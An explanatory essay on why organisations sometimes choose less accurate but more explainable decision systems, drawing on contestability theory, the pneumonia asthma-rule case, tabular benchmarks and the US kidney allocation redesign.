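# Choosing less capable AI systems so that their decisions can be explained and challenged

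## What it means to choose a less capable system, and the reasons given for it

Organisations that use AI to make decisions about people can often choose between more and less capable systems. The most accurate or most independent system is sometimes the hardest to account for, and some organisations choose one whose decisions their staff can explain and the people affected can challenge instead. Hospitals, courts, lenders and welfare offices have faced this choice, and companies that let AI systems act on their behalf now face it too.

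A benefits office might have two systems to choose from. One is a model trained on several years of past claims. It decides each new claim and sends out the letter, and its developers retrain it every month on the latest cases. The other applies written rules. It pays when income is below one limit and savings are below another, and it passes anything the rules do not cover to a clerk. The trained model makes fewer mistakes in tests. But if the rule-based system rejects a claim, the claimant can see which limit she is supposed to have exceeded and can bring a bank statement to show that she did not. If the trained model rejects it, she gets a letter with only the outcome, and the clerk who answers the phone may not know the reason either.

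The office is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use and answers for its decisions. If it picks the rules, it has chosen a less capable system, which means it has given up accuracy, range of tasks, autonomy or learning after release that it could have had. An office that could never have afforded the trained model gives nothing up by using the rules.

### Four separate choices

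The two systems in the example differ in several ways at once, which makes the choice look more all-or-nothing than it is.

A deployer can ask for a simple model, meaning one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow, such as a points score or a short list of rules. The opposite is a black box, a system whose route from input to output people cannot follow. The philosopher Seth Lazar traces this opacity to three sources: secrecy, complexity, and mathematics that even experts find hard to interpret (Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*). A points score that a vendor keeps as a trade secret is therefore a black box to the claimant, even though any clerk could work it out on paper. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, counts regression and decision trees as broadly interpretable, but warns in its guidance *Build your system to ensure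 you are able to extract relevant information* that this depends on how many inputs they process.

A deployer can also narrow the task. The office could use the trained model only for housing claims. The model would be as complex as before, but the office would have less to test and answer for.

A deployer can also limit an AI system's autonomy without making the model simpler. For example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review, while staff make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The most autonomous systems are agents, which choose and carry out their own sequence of actions toward a goal. A deployer that wants less autonomy can instead build a workflow, in which people fix the steps in advance and an AI model is used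 only within some of them.

Finally, the deployer can stop the system from learning after release. A system locked in this way gives the same output for the same input. If a claimant appeals in March against a decision made in January, the office can rerun her case and get the January answer. If the system is retrained every month, the office can do this only if somebody kept the old version.

Each of these choices can be made without the others. A locked system can be a neural network with millions of parameters, and a three-line rule can refuse claims without human supervision. The choices also have different benefits, because a simple model lets the claimant check the reasoning, while limited autonomy means a person has to answer for the decision.

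### Contestability and legitimacy

Deployers and their critics give two main reasons for accepting less capability. The first is contestability, which means that an affected person can get evidence that a decision is wrong and have it reviewed and reversed. The second is legitimacy, which means that people have good reason to accept a decision even when it goes against them.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish descriptive legitimacy, which an institution has to the extent that the public believes in it, from normative legitimacy, which it has only if it meets the conditions that make its power permissible. Volkswagen and Enron had a good deal of descriptive legitimacy until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt also deny that fairness, accuracy or efficiency can substitute for legitimacy, because these concern how well a person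 or company uses power, and why they hold it must be settled first. On their view, a benefits office that hands its decisions to a vendor's model gives the vendor power that good test results do not authorise.

Lazar distinguishes the right to hold power from how that power is used, and his account of its use bears more directly on the choice of system. He argues that when the stakes are high, those in power should use no more of it than their purpose requires. They should follow clear rules that people know in advance, and let anyone facing an adverse decision see the evidence and mount a defence. There must also be some way to challenge their decisions and, ultimately, to replace those in power. Written rules meet these standards far better than a model that finds its own patterns in old claims.

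The duty to explain decisions does not necessarily require simple models. Lazar holds that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and that they must be able to explain their decisions when called on, but need not explain every one. Their explanations should let a reasonably competent citizen tell whether the office is using its power properly. That may require an account of the decision system as a whole, but with far less than full detail.

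The ICO advises organisations to prioritise an interpretable model and avoid black boxes when they use social or demographic data, where bias and discrimination are likely to arise. For biological or physical data, it accepts more complex systems and gives heavy weight to safety and performance where the stakes are high. An organisation that chooses a black box should record why. *Explaining AI in practice*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, acknowledges that this advice is good practice and has no statutory force. The ICO has been reviewing the wider guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, since a new data act became law in June 2025.

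### Explaining, justifying and validating

Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim because its file shows savings of £20,000 and the limit is £16,000. Saying so explains how the office reached the decision. To justify it, the office must also show that the law sets that limit, that the limit applies to this claimant, and that the £20,000 is hers. An accurate explanation can therefore describe a decision that nobody could justify.

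Validation means testing a system on known cases to measure its error rate, which doesn't require knowing how it works inside. Developers often report the result as an AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, treat this evidence as part of the justification for using a model at all. It rests on the model's track record, so even an opaque model can be validated. Experts produce the evidence, and the public is entitled to an assurance that it exists and meets proper standards. The evidence weakens when new cases stop resembling the test cases.

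Even where it holds, it does little for the woman with the disputed savings. A record of 96% correct decisions gives the office a reason to use the system, but she still can't find out whether her decision is among the 4% that are wrong. Huang and Grote point out that the burden of proof also shifts to the person who contests a decision. Developers and deployers have to show that the model is reliable, but she has to find the error in the decision herself.

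### What it takes to overturn a decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the fullest account so far of the grounds a person could find for challenging a decision. It first separates contestability from recourse, which is advice on what a person can change to get a different decision next time, assuming the present decision is correct. For example, "Pay off your credit card and apply again" is recourse, and it doesn't help someone whose card has no balance.

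Their main example is lending. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it cannot know in advance who will. It therefore estimates each applicant's probability of repaying from features such as age and salary, and approves those above a threshold. A refusal can then be wrong in two senses. It is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if the true probability for people with her features is above the threshold but a poor model or faulty records put the bank's estimate below it. A refusal can be normatively incorrect without being epistemically incorrect, as when a bank rightly judges an applicant a bad risk but she would have repaid.

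From this they build four levels of contestability, here with the strongest at the top.

| Level | What the person can show | Evidence that gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges her actual situation | Overruling evidence the system never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her features warrant | Wrong input data; predictive multiplicity |
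| Somewhere contestability | Some similar case gets a wrong decision | Counterfactuals or Anchors, plus a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The probability estimate is off for some similar case | LIME, plus a sound intuition |

The lower half of the table lists the standard tools for explaining black boxes. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have flipped the decision. LIME fits a straight-line approximation to the model around one person's case to show which features pushed the estimate up or down. Anchors searches for a short set of conditions that is enough to keep the model's answer the same for similar cases.

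Freiesleben and colleagues tried all three on a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants. One model, a decision tree with no limit on its depth, refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. LIME's output also indicated that a larger request helped. These results show only that the model errs somewhere near this applicant, and the mistake may be the approval at 1,382. The researchers' proof uses a toy model that doubles low probabilities and approves anyone above a threshold of 50%. It estimates a 40% chance of repayment for an applicant whose true chance is 20%, and correctly refuses her. It estimates 52% for a neighbour whose true chance is 26%, and wrongly approves the loan. The refused applicant can point to the neighbour's approval, but her own refusal is still correct. Most models err somewhere, so finding an error nearby is weak evidence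 against a decision, and it is no evidence if the intuition that a larger request shouldn't help is mistaken.

In the same experiment, the unlimited tree classified about 68% of test applicants correctly, while a tree with at most three questions in a row classified about 73% correctly. Because 70% of the applicants were good risks, approving everyone would have been more accurate than using the unlimited tree. Added complexity does not always improve accuracy, though this comparison proves little in general because the unlimited tree was deliberately overfitted to a small dataset.

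Of the three kinds of evidence that reach the upper half of the table, the least familiar is predictive multiplicity, in which equally well-supported models give different answers about the same person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) measures it with a conflict ratio, the share of comparable models that give the minority answer. If 70 of 100 such models refuse a claim and 30 approve it, the ratio is 0.3. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the chance of error is at least this share, provided the input data are right and the deployer has no good reason to think its own model better than the rest. In the example, 70 models are wrong if the claim should be approved and 30 are wrong if it should be refused, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person.

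Models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree on a large share of individual predictions. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) found that 44% of predictions in a dataset of people at risk of rearrest depended on which of several near-equal models was chosen. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports from the same work that switching to a single model only 1% less accurate could change more than 17% of the predictions. In a study of medical imaging, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The share of images on which a set failed to agree ranged from 1.2% for one model type on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

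This evidence gives reasons both for and against choosing a simpler system. Where many models perform equally well, a simple one may be among them, and the deployer can use it without losing accuracy. Simple models also make the disagreement easier to measure. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that researchers can list every near-equal rival for small decision trees but can only train a sample for complex models. However, Lockfisch and colleagues found that larger networks disagreed less whenever they were also more accurate. On breast ultrasound, moving from 5.3 million to 19.5 million parameters raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of images with full agreement by 12.8 percentage points. A deployer that gives up accuracy may therefore make more people's outcomes depend on which model it happens to use.

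The most ordinary reason to reverse a decision is wrong input data. If the file lists someone else's debts and the correct figures would change the outcome, the decision can be reversed without disputing the model itself. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose bank has an outdated debt-to-income ratio on record. Showing her the record would always reveal the mistake, while a counterfactual explanation would reveal it only if it mentioned that ratio.

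Neglected overruling evidence is evidence missing from the system's data. For example, software may flag a student's essay as cheating, and the student may then produce dated drafts. The result may have been correct for the data the software had, but that data had no field for drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for an ideal model, taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, which is their reason for letting such evidence overrule the output. In practice, no model includes the new evidence, so the student has to persuade a person with the power to reverse the result.

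Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly, as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They confine it to individual decisions, assume full automation for simplicity, and treat complaints about the model as a whole as a matter of justification. They also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and require only the former. This distinction helps with predictive multiplicity. A conflict ratio of 0.3 is a good reason to review a refused claim, even though the refusal may still be more likely right than wrong, while a corrected bank record can be enough by itself to overturn the refusal.

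The three kinds of evidence require access to the file, a way to compare rival models, and a reviewer who can change the outcome. An office could provide all of these while using a black box, so a simple model is not strictly necessary. An office could also publish its rules in full and still ignore every challenge. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) take up an older distinction between nominal transparency, where information is merely available, and effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. A simple model makes effective transparency easier, since a claimant who can follow the calculation can see which entry in her file to check.

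### Counting the errors that survive

A rough formula, purely illustrative, puts accuracy and contestability on one scale:

errors that survive = error rate × (1 − share of errors corrected on challenge)

Suppose the benefits office decides 10,000 claims. The trained model gets 4% wrong, or 400, and challenges correct a fifth of those, leaving 320 wrong decisions. The rules get 6% wrong, or 600, but because people can see what went wrong, challenges correct three fifths, leaving 240. With these error rates, the less accurate system ends with fewer wrong decisions as long as challenges correct more than about 47% of its mistakes.

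The shares are invented, and only appeal records can show how often people challenge decisions. The result also depends on the difference between the shares. If the office could build an appeal process for the trained model that also corrected three fifths of its errors, only 160 errors would remain uncorrected, and this argument for the rules would no longer hold.

The formula leaves out the staff time that appeals take, the weeks claimants spend without money, and the appeals that are wrongly upheld. If reviewers reversed 1% of the 9,400 decisions that the rules got right, they would add 94 errors, which would erase the rules' advantage of 80 unless the trained model's appeals went wrong in the same way. The formula also gives no value to being told the reasons for a decision. Lazar imagines a state that uses its power for good ends but whose citizens cannot find out whether it does so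 legitimately. Such a state could have very few surviving errors, and Lazar's objection to it would still apply.

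## Pneumonia risk: logistic regression chosen over a more accurate neural network

A benefits claimant who wins an appeal still gets her money, though late, but a pneumonia patient wrongly sent home may die before anyone reviews the decision. A hospital therefore needs to find a model's mistakes before relying on it. For this reason, a group of researchers in the 1990s gave up a large gain in accuracy.

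*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which involved several institutions and had funding from Cost-Effective HealthCare (CEHC). The project aimed to estimate each pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. This would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

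Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up the patient's features, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the total into a probability. Given one random patient who died and one who survived, the network would assign the higher risk to the patient who died about 86% of the time, and logistic regression about 77%. On a second dataset the network's lead was only about 0.02. Despite the network's higher accuracy, the team decided to proceed only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression.

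### The asthma rule

The team was also testing a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the network, but anyone could read its output. Caruana, who had helped train the network, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that one night the program produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

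The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. When they had pneumonia, hospitals usually admitted them, often straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A program trained on these records therefore associated asthma with a lower risk of death.

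A hospital deciding whether to send people with asthma home needs to know how often they would die there, but the records show how often they die when they get the usual care. If the hospital treats the recorded death rate as the risk of sending them home, it withholds the treatment that made that rate low.

The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, because it was trained on similar records and fitted them better. Caruana and colleagues list several ways the team could have repaired it, such as retraining it without the asthma patients or removing asthma from its inputs. (Caruana later wrote that removing such variables does not solve the problem. One likely reason is that related inputs, such as wheezing, can carry the same signal.) The team rejected the network because nobody could tell what else was wrong with it. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia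 also received aggressive treatment, the network might rate pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing. Logistic regression had made the asthma mistake too, but the team could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

Evidence that the worry was justified came twenty years later, when a newer readable model, trained on one of the project's datasets, also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, and say that the original project had not recognised either problem. This also counts against relying on readability alone, because the project had readable models and still missed these patterns. The asthma rule stood out because it was a single surprising sentence, whereas a modest negative weight in a list of dozens is easier to overlook.

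### How a doctor edits an additive model

The newer model is a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, its formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death and β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one feature, such as age, into a number of risk points. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The training program first fits the single-feature curves, then adds the pairs that best explain the remaining errors. The pneumonia model has 46 single-feature terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. A doctor can view each curve as a graph and each pair as a heat map.

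Because the model adds its terms together, a doctor can change one without changing the others. Suppose a patient with asthma starts from a baseline of −2.2, her age and test results add 0.7, and the asthma term subtracts 0.3 (the numbers are invented). Her total is −1.8, which corresponds to a 14% risk of death. If the doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the total rises to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. If the doctor redraws the term so that asthma adds 0.3, the risk is 23%. A hospital that admits everyone above 15% would send her home under the original model but admit her after either edit.

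The doctor can see that −0.3 is wrong but can't get the right number from the data, which include few people with asthma who went without prompt care. The new value is therefore a medical judgement. The doctor also has to check any pairs that include asthma, and related terms, such as the one for chronic lung disease, may still contain part of the same error. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the graphs as evidence of causes, since a curve can change when the developers add or remove another feature.

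### What readability cost in 2015

Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on two hospital tasks. The first used data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. The second was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using about 196,000 patients for training and 101,000 for testing, with 3,956 features per patient. The two black-box methods, random forests and boosted trees, each combine many decision trees.

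| Method | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs had the highest AUC on pneumonia and was 0.0002 behind boosted trees on readmission, so a hospital would have lost almost no accuracy by choosing it. Logistic regression was about 0.014 below the best model on pneumonia and 0.031 below it on readmission. Much of the pneumonia gap came from cutting continuous measurements such as age into bands. When the researchers gave the additive model the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

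These results do not show that the 1990s team could have matched the network's full accuracy with a readable model. The 2015 comparison used the dataset on which the network had led by only 0.02, not the one on which it had led by 0.09. It also covered only two tasks, and the researchers who ran it had helped to invent the winning method.

The readmission model is also "readable" only in a loose sense. It has 4,456 terms, and the paper explains it by showing the six that raised the risk most for each of three patients. For one of them, four of the six were counts of recent hospital stays. A doctor can check a prediction this way, but nobody will look through 4,456 graphs for another error like the asthma rule. The team had rejected the neural network because they could not search it for unknown errors, and much of that difficulty returns with a model this large.

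### The case for putting accuracy first

The philosopher Alex London drew a different lesson from the pneumonia study in 2019. He argued that we expect experts to explain their advice because in fields such as structural engineering they know the causes well enough to do so. Doctors often lack that knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Confident explanations have also done harm. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Doctors' judgements about individual patients are often as opaque as a neural network.

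London thinks patients are safer with the system that performs best in tests, whether or not anyone can explain it. Less accurate models lead to missed diagnoses and unnecessary procedures, and people who prefer simple models as a general rule accept these harms without showing that patients get anything in return. The pneumonia team's choice had this drawback. On the first dataset, logistic regression put nine more pairs of patients in every 100 in the wrong order than the neural network did, and some of those patients would have been sick people whom it scored as low risk.

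London also denies that the network was wrong about asthma. It correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and a hospital could have used it to find groups of patients who needed more than that. The mistake was using it to answer a different question. Caruana accepts much of this. He notes that an insurer setting aside money for future treatment would want the model to count asthma as lowering the risk of death, and that the pattern was dangerous only because of the planned use.

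The comparison with aspirin fails because the two tests measured different things. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and withhold it from others, so they test what doctors will later do. The network's AUC came from old records. The patients with asthma in the test set had received the same prompt care as those in the training set and had also mostly survived, so rating them as low risk generally raised the network's score. A larger test set from the same hospitals would have made the AUC more precise without revealing the error, and correcting the asthma term could even have lowered the score.

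London himself asks for more than a good AUC. He wants developers to validate a system for the specific decision it will support and to compare it with standard care in trials on new patients. Neither the network nor the logistic regression had passed such a test for deciding whom to send home, and the regression's corrected asthma weight was a doctor's estimate. The researchers did plan a clinical trial, but a trial could have exposed the asthma error in the network only by sending people with asthma home and counting the deaths. Being able to read the model helped most here, because reading one rule exposed the error without putting anyone at risk.

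A careful team might have found the problem without a readable model by first asking what treatment each group in the records had received. London's argument is strongest where the prediction does not change the treatment that produced the data, as when a system reads a scan and a later biopsy shows whether it was right. In admission decisions, test accuracy is a much weaker guide to what will happen when the hospital acts on the model. Caruana, who works on readable models, thinks such cases are common. He told the North Carolina Medical Journal in 2024 that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for its intended use, though this reflects only his own experience.

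### How large the gap is now

In recent medical studies, the gap between logistic regression and boosted trees is often small. *Prediction of in-hospital death among patients admitted to a tertiary care hospital* reports an AUC of 0.904 for logistic regression and 0.916 for XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, on a task close to that of the pneumonia project. Given 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, XGBoost would correctly order about one more pair. The corresponding figures in *Predicting mental health risk in adolescents using interpretable machine learning* are 0.805 and 0.806. In *Optimizing cardiovascular disease diagnosis through machine learning models integrating oxidized low-density lipoprotein*, boosted trees led by 0.018, a statistically significant difference. These results fit the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that there is often no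 trade-off between accuracy and readability.

Small studies can make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* found 0.881 for logistic regression and 0.885 for XGBoost, but it had only 78 patients and could not reliably have detected a difference below about 0.03. *Clinical and radiographic factors associated with surgical approach selection*, a preliminary study of hip replacements, found 0.865 for logistic regression and 0.958 for a random forest. Averaging over five splits of the data reduced that gap from 0.093 to 0.036.

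Moving from old records to new patients can affect performance more than the choice of model does. In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease*, the best system's AUC fell from 0.952 on past data to 0.888 on a later group of patients. That drop of 0.064 is several times the usual gap between logistic regression and boosted trees.

The best current comparison of methods for tabular data in general is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 51 datasets chosen from 1,053. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, with a standard random forest set at 1,000 points. A method rated 400 points above another should beat the lower-rated one on about 91% of datasets. The figures below cover the 38 classification datasets and come from the leaderboard published this autumn in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The explainable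 boosting machine is a later version of the additive model with pairs. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best method on each dataset was.

| Method | Can people read it? | Elo | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 1,070 | 32% |
| Random forest | No | 1,185 | 25% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes, term by term | 1,302 | 22% |
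| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,416 | 19% |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | No | 1,929 | 4% |

The additive model still beats random forests, as it did in 2015, but is now somewhat behind boosted trees, which should win on about two datasets in three. It is much further behind tabular foundation models, a newer kind of black box. These are networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial, that make predictions for a new table from the examples in it. One of them, LimiX-2, should beat the additive model on about 97 datasets in 100.

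Elo is based on wins regardless of their size, so the last column better shows what a deployer gives up. If a readable model has an AUC of 0.85 and the remaining 0.15 is counted as its error, cutting that error by 22% would raise the AUC to about 0.88. This is a rough upper estimate, because nobody knows in advance which method will be best on a new dataset. The medical studies above did not compare their models with foundation models, so their small gaps may understate what a hospital now gives up by choosing logistic regression.

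TabArena splits each dataset at random into training and test cases, so learning the asthma pattern would improve a model's score, just as it did on the old test data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) report that their additive model ranked 7th of 32 methods on classification and 11th of 29 on regression across 300 ordinary datasets. They then held out whole regions of the data so that the test cases differed from the training cases. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. But two datasets account for more than half of the average advantage, and the researchers assumed that the link between features and outcome stayed the same. In the pneumonia case that link would have changed, because the hospital would have changed the treatment. The additive model also uses every possible pair of features, which would mean 1,035 heat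 maps for the pneumonia data.

A deployer that wants a readable model still has to try several kinds. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. Developers can also use a black box to build a better readable model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to find important combinations of features, then adds them to an additive model. This narrows the accuracy gap with black boxes, but some of the combinations involve three or more features, which can't be shown on a single heat map. A hospital using the finished model can still inspect each term and remove any its doctors reject.

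## Kidney allocation: a formula rejected as too hard to explain

Doctors could read a pneumonia model to find its mistakes. When a formula ranks patients for donated kidneys, the patients also need a reason to accept the result, because even if the formula works perfectly, most of them go without a kidney on any given day. The United States spent ten years rewriting its kidney formula and dropped the most ambitious version partly because it was too complicated.

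The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which Congress created in 1984, sets the rules for allocating kidneys from dead donors. In 2003 its board ordered a review of those rules. The original rules had favoured patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. Better anti-rejection drugs made matching less important, the waiting list grew, and the time a patient had waited came to outweigh everything else. *The Kidney Allocation System* (Friedewald, Samana and colleagues, 2013) says the system achieved only one goal, giving transplants to the people who had waited longest.

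This wasted kidneys. A 70-year-old could receive a kidney from a 20-year-old donor and die while it still had decades of use left. A 25-year-old could receive an old kidney, outlive it and rejoin the list. According to OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), transplanted kidneys were by then most often lost because the patient died while the kidney still worked. Almost 79,000 people were waiting at the time.

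### How LYFT would have ranked patients

The committee proposed a formula called Life Years from Transplant, or LYFT. It estimated how long a patient would live with a particular kidney and subtracted how long the same patient would live on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood. Both estimates were medians, the point by which half of similar patients have died. In OPTN's example, a 55-year-old with diabetes would live 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 years without one, a gain of 3.6 years. The full calculation also counted each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year, because patients report a worse quality of life on dialysis. It used 17 facts about the patient, the donor and the match between them, including the patient's body mass index and blood albumin and the donor's cause of death.

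In its purest form, the plan would have offered each kidney to whoever gained the most years from it. The version that OPTN published in 2008 mixed LYFT with time on dialysis:

score = 0.8 × LYFT × (1 − DPI) + DT × (0.8 × DPI + 0.2) + 4 × CPRA/100

DT is the number of years the patient has been on dialysis. DPI rates the donor's kidney from 0 (likely to last longest) to 1 (likely to fail soonest). CPRA is the percentage of donors whose kidneys the patient's immune system would reject. It adds at most four points for patients who are hard to match.

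In an invented example, two patients have a CPRA of zero. The first would gain 10 years from a transplant and has had one year of dialysis. The second would gain 3.6 years and has had six years of dialysis. For an excellent kidney with a DPI of 0.1, the first patient scores 7.5 and the second 4.3. For a poor one with a DPI of 0.9, the first scores 1.7 and the second 5.8. The example keeps each patient's LYFT fixed, although in practice it would also change with the kidney. So a patient could be near the top of the list for one kidney and far down it for another the next day, without any change in her health.

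OPTN projected that this mixed plan would gain over 3,000 years of life in its first year.

### Too complicated, and unfair to older patients

OPTN presented the idea at a public forum in Dallas in February 2007. David Robinson, a researcher who later wrote a book about the redesign, described the meeting in a talk for the research institute Data & Society. Hundreds of surgeons, nurses, patients and donors came. The first speaker without a medical degree or a doctorate was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer whose inherited disease was slowly destroying his kidneys. He had looked after himself, so he would need a transplant later in life. A rule that maximised years of life would put him at a disadvantage for that, and would later do the same to his daughters, who had the same disease. After the meeting, the committee gave up the pure version of LYFT and worked on the mixed one.

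The mixed plan went to a second forum, in St Louis in January 2009, and met strong public opposition. People made two separate complaints about LYFT.

One objection was that LYFT was too complicated. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, from 2012, records that people thought it had too many variables and that matching every kidney to a patient this way would be too unpredictable to work. Doctors found the formula hard to explain to patients. Hospitals also worried that they could not tell which patients were likely to get an offer soon, because the rankings changed from one kidney to the next, and those are the only patients whose medical tests they keep up to date.

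The other complaint was that LYFT would give fewer kidneys to older people and people with diabetes, who on average gain fewer years from a transplant. In a simulation Robinson showed in his talk, the share of transplants going to people in their twenties tripled and the share going to people over 50 roughly halved. Transplant surgeons did not all support LYFT either. Freeman, Matas and colleagues, giving the view of the American Society of Transplant Surgeons in *Moving kidney allocation forward*, saw some advantages in the plan but wrote that including LYFT "raised many questions".

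Only the first complaint is a reason to want a simpler formula. A rule that gave every kidney to the youngest compatible patient would be easy to explain, but it would treat Grawe worse than LYFT did. The committee's next proposal, made partly to reduce complexity, was to give priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. That rule was also easy to understand, but the committee dropped it in 2011 after advice that it could amount to age discrimination.

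### The score that replaced it

The rules that took effect on 4 December 2014 use a score called estimated post-transplant survival, or EPTS. It needs four facts: the patient's age, whether she has diabetes, how long she has been on dialysis and whether she has had a transplant before. Like the additive models used for pneumonia, it is a sum of terms. For a patient over 25 without diabetes, the formula that OPTN published comes down to

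score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if she has had a transplant + 0.130 if she has not started dialysis

A higher score means a shorter expected life after the transplant. OPTN converts the score to a percentage that shows where the patient stands among everyone waiting. Friedewald and colleagues published a table of examples, and a reader can work through two of them by hand.

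A 40-year-old with five years of dialysis gets 0.705 for age and 0.564 for dialysis, a total of 1.27, which the table converts to 17%. A 50-year-old who has not started dialysis gets 1.175 for age and 0.130 for the last term, a total of 1.31, or 18%. Both are in the top fifth. Five years of dialysis added about as much to the younger patient's score as nine more years of age would have.

Diabetes matters far more, adding 1.262 and slightly changing the other terms. If the 40-year-old had diabetes, the total would be 2.13 and the patient would drop out of the top fifth.

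OPTN uses the score only to give adults in the top fifth priority for the fifth of kidneys that should last longest. Children, past organ donors and the patients who are hardest to match still go ahead of many of them. Within each group, patients mainly earn points for waiting, at one point a year, and OPTN now counts the wait from the start of dialysis, even for patients who joined the list much later. If the same kidney suits both of the patients above, the 40-year-old will probably get it, and the hospital can tell the other patient why: "She has been on dialysis for five years and you have not started."

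A patient can also check this score. She knows her age and medical history, and if the hospital has recorded the wrong date for her first dialysis, she can have it corrected. To check a LYFT ranking, she would also have needed medical details about the donor. Most people still wouldn't do the arithmetic in their heads, since the complete formula has nine terms and a logarithm. But the score changes slowly and nearly always rises, because people get older and spend longer on dialysis. This addresses much of the hospitals' complaint about unpredictable rankings.

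### What the simpler system gave up

OPTN used a c-statistic, a version of the AUC for how long patients live, to measure how well EPTS predicts survival. EPTS reached 0.693, and a model with every available predictor reached about 0.71. Using only four facts therefore meant putting roughly two more pairs of patients in every 100 in the wrong order. The score that ranks liver patients in the US reached 0.867.

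Friedewald and colleagues admit that EPTS is poor at telling similar patients apart, but defend it as a way of sorting people into two broad groups. That is reasonable for most of the list, but the two groups still need a cutoff. A patient at 19% gets priority for the best kidneys and a patient at 21% does not, though the score is a weak guide to which of them will live longer.

The loss in years of life was much larger. The table below gives their modelled results for the strategies that the committee considered.

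| Strategy | Years of life gained from each year's transplants | Share of transplants going to people aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Most years of life, kidneys shared nationally | 34,026 | 10% |
| Most years of life, kidneys kept local | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching plus longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching for the top fifth (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

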